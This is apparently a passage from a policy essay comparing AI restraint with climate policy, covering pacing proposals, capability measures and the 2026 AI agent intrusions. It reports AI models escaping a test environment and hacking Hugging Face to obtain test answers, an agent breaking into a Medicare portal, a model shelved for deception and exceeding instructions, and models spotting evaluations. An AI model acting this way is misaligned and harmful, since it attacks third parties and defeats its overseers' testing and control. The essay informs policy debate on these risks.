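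More safety work on existing designs comes closest to a true substitute, because users keep most of what they want. But useful traits can be hard to separate from dangerous ones. Persistence is much of what makes an agent worth paying for, but OpenAI had to weigh GPT-6.1 Astra's increased persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

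Slower development would postpone AI's benefits without eliminating any of them, but some people would die before the benefits arrived. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Amodei expects an extra year or two to cut the risk by much more. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that developers would waste the time, should reject the delay.

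Prices also work against a substitute for advanced AI. Solar power became cheaper relative to coal, but the most capable AI models are getting cheaper too. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. A safer design would have to match a price that keeps falling. Even then, people might use it alongside the riskier systems, much as renewables for years mostly added to the world's energy supply rather than displacing fossil fuels.

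### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and Musk announced his own AI company in July.

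The signatories offered a substitute of sorts by suggesting that society could enjoy the benefits of the systems it already had. Customers would have lost little during the six-month pause, because no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in that time. The loss would have come later, when the next generation of models arrived up to six months late. The pause letter's failure is therefore weak evidence that people could not bear to go without stronger AI, especially since each laboratory also had reason to fear that its rivals would carry on.

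The institute's next major appeal, in October 2025, had no time limit. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

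The October statement shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it. The public would also give up less than under the pause letter, because the signatories welcomed useful AI tools and nobody has yet used a superintelligence. The main losers would be the companies and investors counting on it and the people it might have cured. But no major government has adopted the ban, and a few companies with a great deal to lose can be a serious obstacle, as Mancur Olson's theory predicts.

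### Pacing and the waiting period

By 2026 the discussion had moved from pausing AI to pacing it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as slowing development when institutions can't keep up and speeding it up when they can. He thinks a pause would be a blunder if it meant resuming later in a worse position. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals that supporters don't endorse, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

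On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

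Asking for the ability to slow AI development is easier than asking anyone to slow down, and it takes no product away from anybody. That may be why OpenAI could endorse the idea as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman was similarly tentative in a podcast interview after the company's agents broke into other firms' systems that month, saying that developers might have to slow down so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

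Dario Amodei's plan of 30 November proposes a law that would impose a waiting period on each significantly more capable AI model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use the model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

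Unlike a pause, the waiting period would let a company sell the new model straight away, so customers would only have to wait somewhat longer for its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the company may still use the model for safety and security research during that time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors to keep up with rivals.

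A 60-day wait to use a new model delays the next one by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the older model. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If losing the newest model removed all that help, research would run at about half speed for 60 days, and the company would lose about 30 days of progress. Older models would still provide some help, so the loss would be smaller, at least until new models speed up research much more than today's do.

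The delays add up over several generations of AI systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait, applied throughout the same period, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next system puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

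Lifland likes the waiting period but thinks making AI safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with the Chinese government. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that even if six more generations separate today's models from ones nobody can stop, six 14-day waits would gain only 84 days, assuming all progress stops during each wait. If progress continues at half speed during the waits, the gain is 42 days.

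Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its rivals do. The usual objection is that someone else would build the same thing. Bregman says that if California stops data centres, they will go to Texas, and if Texas stops them too, to Abu Dhabi. Something similar happens in climate policy. When one group of countries cuts emissions, some polluting industry moves abroad, which economists call leakage. A 2012 comparison of economic models by Christoph Böhringer and colleagues put leakage at 5% to 19% of the cut, so most of the benefit survives. AI restraint is easier to undo, because leaving a dangerous model unbuilt achieves little if a rival builds it a few months later, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids emitting reduces warming whatever its neighbours do.

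Amodei's proposed law met a chilly reception outside Anthropic in the first days, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the plan, including that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he doubts Amodei's belief that careful work at a moderately slower pace can make the risk very small. If that belief is wrong, much longer delays would be needed, and more safety work on the same systems would not be an adequate substitute for them.

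### What two companies gave up

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their own systems first. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

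The restriction does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. By Bregman's figures, its annualised revenue rose from $30 billion in April to $45 billion in May, while its best model, Mythos, was off the market. It might have earned still more by selling Mythos. Honest security researchers outside the chosen group probably lost the most.

It is less clear how much safety the two months provided. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. On that estimate, the two months defenders had the model to themselves were less than a third of the time others might have needed to catch up. Bregman notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had found in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also discover and exploit critical flaws, so Anthropic was not holding back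 a wholly unique ability.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the model's own conduct. The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new top model, and they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

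Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI some credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to make such a decision. A rule could also hold every developer to the same standard, so that a careful company wouldn't lose customers to a careless one. Resources similarly argues that no company has an incentive to slow down without federal rules.

Both cases suggest that briefly holding back a new model does a company little harm, but they are poor evidence about a long restraint. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that six weeks matters in a race where the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that held back for a year might lose its lead, then its customers, and eventually the staff and money it needs to build anything. Investors at least tolerated a brief restraint. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in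 early trading on the day it disclosed the 14-day wait and the training delay, though one morning's price is a weak guide to what shareholders will accept.

### Systems in use and systems not yet built

Climate policy has to replace equipment that people already own. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and other fuel-burning equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if they ran for their normal lifespans. That was more than the world could emit and still have a good chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming. Cutting emissions fast enough therefore meant scrapping equipment that still worked, which its owners opposed.

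Most proposals to restrain AI concern systems that don't exist yet. No business depended on GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI shelved it, so none had to rebuild. Taking away a model that people already use is much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, without warning. Although GPT-5 was more capable, users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

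The missing-substitute explanation is therefore weaker for AI than it was for climate. It plausibly explains why so few politicians support a ban or a long pause, but not why there is no federal law on audits and incident reports, since such a law would take hardly anything away from users. Even the release ban in California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk.

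But this advantage is shrinking. More than a billion people use AI, and each new generation becomes part of their work soon after its release. According to Bregman, four technology companies will together spend three times as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 as was spent on the Marshall Plan, which rebuilt Europe after the Second World War. AI companies are still less committed to their existing hardware than energy companies are. A coal plant can run for 40 years, while AI chips are out of date within about five, and a data centre built for the next model can also run the present one.

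The financial commitments may be harder to undo. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, at a price that makes sense only if it later sells much better models. Its shareholders stand to lose from limits on systems nobody has built, just as an oil company's shareholders lose if its reserves stay in the ground. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January 2027, the month the new Congress first meets.

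## The search for an AI equivalent of the temperature record

Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to each significantly more capable model, so someone would have to define "significantly." Climate negotiators had an easier job because they could measure emissions in tonnes and warming in degrees. If AI has no such measure, governments may find it harder to agree that a danger is growing and to write a rule against it.

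### What climate scientists could measure, and when

Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in March 1958. The air there held about 315 parts per million then and about 425 by 2024. The atmosphere mixes everyone's emissions, so one instrument on a mountain could track the total without help from any company or government. That independence was valuable because, as Frazier and McCormick (2026) point out on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, climate policy relied for decades on figures that countries and companies reported about themselves.

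Global temperature took more work to measure. In 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar combined records from 147 weather stations and found that the land had warmed by about 0.3°C in 50 years. A global average is a statistical estimate, for which researchers have to fill gaps in the records and correct for changes in how temperature was measured. Sailors, for example, once measured the temperature of seawater in buckets and later at the engine intake, which gives a warmer reading.

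Neither record shows on its own that people are causing the warming. To show that, scientists also needed to estimate how much the climate varies naturally and find a pattern that would distinguish one cause from another. A brighter sun, for instance, would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. In its first assessment in 1990, the IPCC said the warming so far could still be natural and that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. Researchers then added the cooling effect of sulphate pollution to their models, and the predicted patterns matched the observations better. In 1995, 37 years after Keeling began taking measurements, the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

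### Measures of cause, state and harm

Carbon dioxide levels measure the cause of global warming, and temperature measures how the climate is changing. Neither measures harm, such as deaths in heatwaves or lost crops, and governments have never agreed on a measure that does. US officials put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide as low as $1 in Donald Trump's first term and at $190 under Joe Biden, mainly because the two administrations gave different weights to future generations and foreigners.

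The candidates for AI fall into the same groups:

| What it measures | Climate | AI | Main weakness of the AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Emissions, carbon dioxide in the air | Computing power, pretraining loss | Developers can gain ability in other ways |
| Changing state | Global temperature | METR's time horizon, capability indexes | Covers mostly tasks that are easy to score |
| Harm | Deaths and damage | Incident counts, expert surveys | Cannot count a catastrophe that has not happened |

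Computing power is the easiest to count. If 50,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. But better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computing power in a little over two years. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, traps about the same amount of heat however efficiently someone burned the fuel.

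### How METR times a task

The best-known measure of how AI is changing comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, has compared METR's chart to Keeling's curve, which tracks carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The temperature record is a closer match, because the chart tracks what AI can do rather than what developers put into it.

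METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task while it times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. About four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR could not get usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version it used until May 2026, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those tasks.

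A model then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and METR fits α and β to each model's results. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7, it should succeed about 80% of the time on half-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. A manager who needs work done correctly 80% of the time could therefore rely on this model only for tasks of up to about half an hour.

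The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

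### The latest values and what they leave out

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of four minutes. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours. Two and a half months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR updated its test with much longer tasks in November 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

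The horizon has also been growing faster. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) put its doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, or about 3.6-fold growth a year, and at 130.8 days since 2023, or about 7-fold growth a year. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, or about 10-fold growth a year.

Long horizons are much less certain than short ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is partly why it needed the new tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on the older test's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the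 runs that the software had scored as successes.

Adding longer tasks will get harder. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled labour, but four people attempting a one-year task at the same time would still need a year, during which the horizon would grow about tenfold at the latest pace. METR therefore has to estimate more of the completion times, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI's abilities as "harder to measure" in the title of the November update.

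The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its human times are too long rather than too short, because its testers know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

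Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has even intervals as degrees Celsius do. This matters more for claims that progress is speeding up than for a government that wants a warning threshold. The harm from warming doesn't rise evenly with each degree either.

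A bigger problem is that success on the tests may not carry over to ordinary work. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

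A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If ability at real work grew as fast as METR's measure, it would trail by about 18 months. Naam argues that it is growing more slowly, so the gap is widening. Whether he is right matters more than the factor itself, because policymakers need to know whether the lag is 18 months or much longer.

### OpenAI's loss data

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by this loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A model that gives each correct next word or fragment a probability of 50% has a perplexity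 of 2, and one that gives each a probability of 80% has a perplexity of 1.25.

Pachocki published results for 13 models tested on a small sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and then by about 14%. Each further improvement normally takes far more computing power than the last, so a change this sharp needs an explanation.

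AI may have begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more mundane possibility. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and the model it finished in about March combined two years of research. If this is right, much of the jump came from applying a backlog of research all at once, and progress should slow when the backlog runs out. Several more models would help to settle the question.

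Loss also misses large gains in capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an OpenAI graph that shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

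A limit on loss would therefore push developers towards those later stages. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and welcomed shared measures, but warned that limiting loss has drawbacks. Companies could get more out of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can create its own alignment problems. They could also use the time below the limit to find better training methods, then advance suddenly once they were allowed to cross it.

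Capability indexes do not show the sudden break seen in the loss data. METR researchers suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that this may be because models differ in how well they turn extra written output into better answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

Climate scientists had a similar disagreement. From 1990, satellite data seemed to show that the lower atmosphere was hardly warming, while thermometers on the ground showed the surface warming. Sceptics cited the satellite data for years. Other scientists then reworked the data and found errors, including inadequate correction for the satellites' drifting orbits, and by about 2006 most of the discrepancy had gone.

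Outsiders can't check AI measurements as thoroughly as they can check the temperature record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern about helping its competitors, but the redactions mean that other researchers have to take much of the result on trust.

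### Capability is not danger

A more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. A model with a 40-hour horizon that refuses to help with weapons and runs under close supervision may be safer than a weaker one that anyone can download and modify. Danger depends on what a model can do, what it tends to do, who can use it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Time horizon and loss cover only the first.

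Researchers do test how models tend to behave, but models increasingly recognise the tests. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart. Models often detect that their surroundings look fake or that a task is a trap, so a good score may show only that a model behaves well when it detects a test. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* adds that the organisations building AI also learn what evaluators look for. Thermometers have faults too, but measuring the weather doesn't change it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee.

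Incident counts come closer to measuring harm, but they depend on who is looking for incidents and how many people use the technology. If the number of users triples while reported incidents double, the rate per user has fallen by a third. Stricter reporting laws would raise the count even if the technology were no more dangerous. Above all, a run of small incidents may not help much in estimating the chance of a very large one.

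Surveys are the only direct attempt to measure the risk of catastrophe. In the largest, which AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5%, a figure behind many headlines. Respondents who were instead asked about such a disaster resulting from a failure to control AI gave a median of 10%. A disaster that AI causes in one particular way can't be likelier than a disaster that AI causes in any way, so the answers depend partly on the wording.

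Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months and barely converged. The forecasters later proved too cautious about AI progress. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the experts had given it 8.6%. This is a reason to trust the forecasters less about AI's abilities, but it doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

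### Who turns measurements into agreement

The IPCC's authors review published work rather than conduct new research, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. In Madrid in November 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a strong statement about human influence, and the meeting settled on the word "discernible" after long argument. The procedure is slow and tends to produce cautious wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily call it foreign propaganda later.

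Two bodies now do comparable work on AI:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Who writes | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | Over 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio | 40 members serving as individuals |
| Who has the last word | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The experts | The panel |
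| How often | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year |

The International AI Safety Report comes out much faster than IPCC reports, though even a yearly report dates quickly. Its second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, the same week as Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was more than twice that of Anthropic's previous best model. Governments don't negotiate the text, so it can be blunter, but they can also ignore it more easily. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

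The UN panel has broader membership but a weaker link to the United States, the country that matters most. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate, like the summit declarations, covers only civil uses of AI.

In September, panel members warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026). The report appeared ten days after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. People can dislike the rhetoric and still think the risk is serious, and climate scientists have also criticised campaigners who described 1.5°C as a cliff edge. But neither body has produced a statement on loss of control comparable to the IPCC's 1995 sentence. The International AI Safety Report records that experts disagree about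 how likely loss of control is. A panel can summarise scientific agreement where it exists, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

### What a better measure could change

The temperature record did have political effects. In July 1996, seven months after the IPCC adopted its finding, the Clinton administration endorsed the science and for the first time supported binding emission targets. The Senate still passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution a year later. Robert Byrd already accepted the warning about the climate, so more precise temperature data would not have changed his vote.

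Public opinion is even less encouraging, since Democrats and Republicans moved apart on warming as the evidence grew stronger. Bregman recalls Al Gore riding a scissor lift in 2006 to follow the projected line for carbon dioxide up a giant screen, and the senator who later brought a snowball into the chamber to mock the idea of warming. Bregman thinks METR's graph is even scarier than Gore's, but the climate record gives reason to doubt that a scary graph will be enough to persuade the public.

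Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with helping to start the campaign for an AI slowdown, including the advocacy of Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." Getting people's attention is useful, but climate scientists had it by 1988 and policy was still delayed.

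Measurements are more useful when they make a particular rule enforceable. *Building technology to drive AI governance* gives the example of methane, which leaked from oil and gas operations in vast amounts until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. The European Union then required imported fossil fuels to meet satellite-verified standards. Unlike the global temperature, a satellite image can identify whose pipe is leaking. Similarly, officials could assign each country a Kyoto target in tonnes of greenhouse gases, but nobody can assign a country its share of the Paris goal in degrees.

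An AI law would likewise need a number that a regulator could assign to each developer. Time horizon could trigger stricter testing, provided that the tasks remained hard enough to measure new models. The law could set a limit on loss if companies also had to disclose how much their models gained from later training. Either measure might weaken the demand for proof, because legislators could agree in advance to act at a certain level. But a single limit on loss could not yet apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that scores vary with the training data and the way text is split up, so a regulator could not tell from the two published curves which company was ahead.

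## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the speed of the response

Legislators who distrust a forecast or a chart may still respond to an accident. In the summer of 2026 several companies admitted that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The Australian and American governments both responded within weeks, but neither response had become law by early December.

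### What the agents did

The best-known intrusion was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In mid-July it disclosed that an AI agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions on its systems over a weekend. It did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped a closed test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

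Days later, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August (ABC News, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

One of the June cases involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

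| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face discloses its intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| Late July and early August | Anthropic and Meta disclose their cases |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team logs the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare |
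| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 10 November | Australia announces plans for a regulator |
| 3 December | The six companies agree to dates for the accord |

The Australian dates up to 10 September come from government emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and another 29 to tell the agency, and the government took the last 14. Some of those 14 days were lost because OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff did not check until the next afternoon. Albanese's office heard about the breach only after nine days.

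Some observers pointed out that people had deliberately switched off safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, predicted that this reply would take the urgency out of the Hugging Face case. The reply is a fair point about why the models were willing to hack, but OpenAI had not switched off the barriers around its test environment, and the models got through them and attacked a real company. The Medicare agent also lacked the safeguards of a public model, but nobody had given it a hacking test, so its breach is harder to explain away, even though it did less damage than the one at Hugging Face.

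### Australia's plans

Within a day of Albanese's announcement, Australian officials were considering laws for 2027 that might require AI companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government also ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations.

The plans of 10 November go beyond breach reporting. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a regulator that could penalise companies for inadequate security, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report incidents quickly. Agencies will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company would commit a crime if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The standards would apply to every leading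 AI company that wants to operate in Australia. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), these companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the company's intentions for the model.

None of this is law yet, and the government has not said how large the penalties would be. It isn't clear that OpenAI broke an existing law. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people who could test the models.

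The breach led to surprisingly ambitious plans, given that Albanese called its direct effects minor. One reason is that the government was already preparing national AI standards, and the breach strengthened the case for them. Another may be that none of the leading AI developers is Australian, so foreign firms would bear most of the cost. Those firms have fewer allies in the Australian parliament than in Congress, although Australia does want their data centres.

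### The White House Accord

The American response was faster but required less of the companies. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's admission, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

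The accord had no deadlines until December. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

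According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a direct response to the summer's intrusions. But the promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December and wait years for a report without missing a deadline.

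A voluntary promise can have some legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving its customers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. The history is not encouraging, though. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised the Biden administration in July 2023 that they would let outsiders test their models, yet three years later hiring an outside auditor was still a new commitment.

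### What already binds the companies

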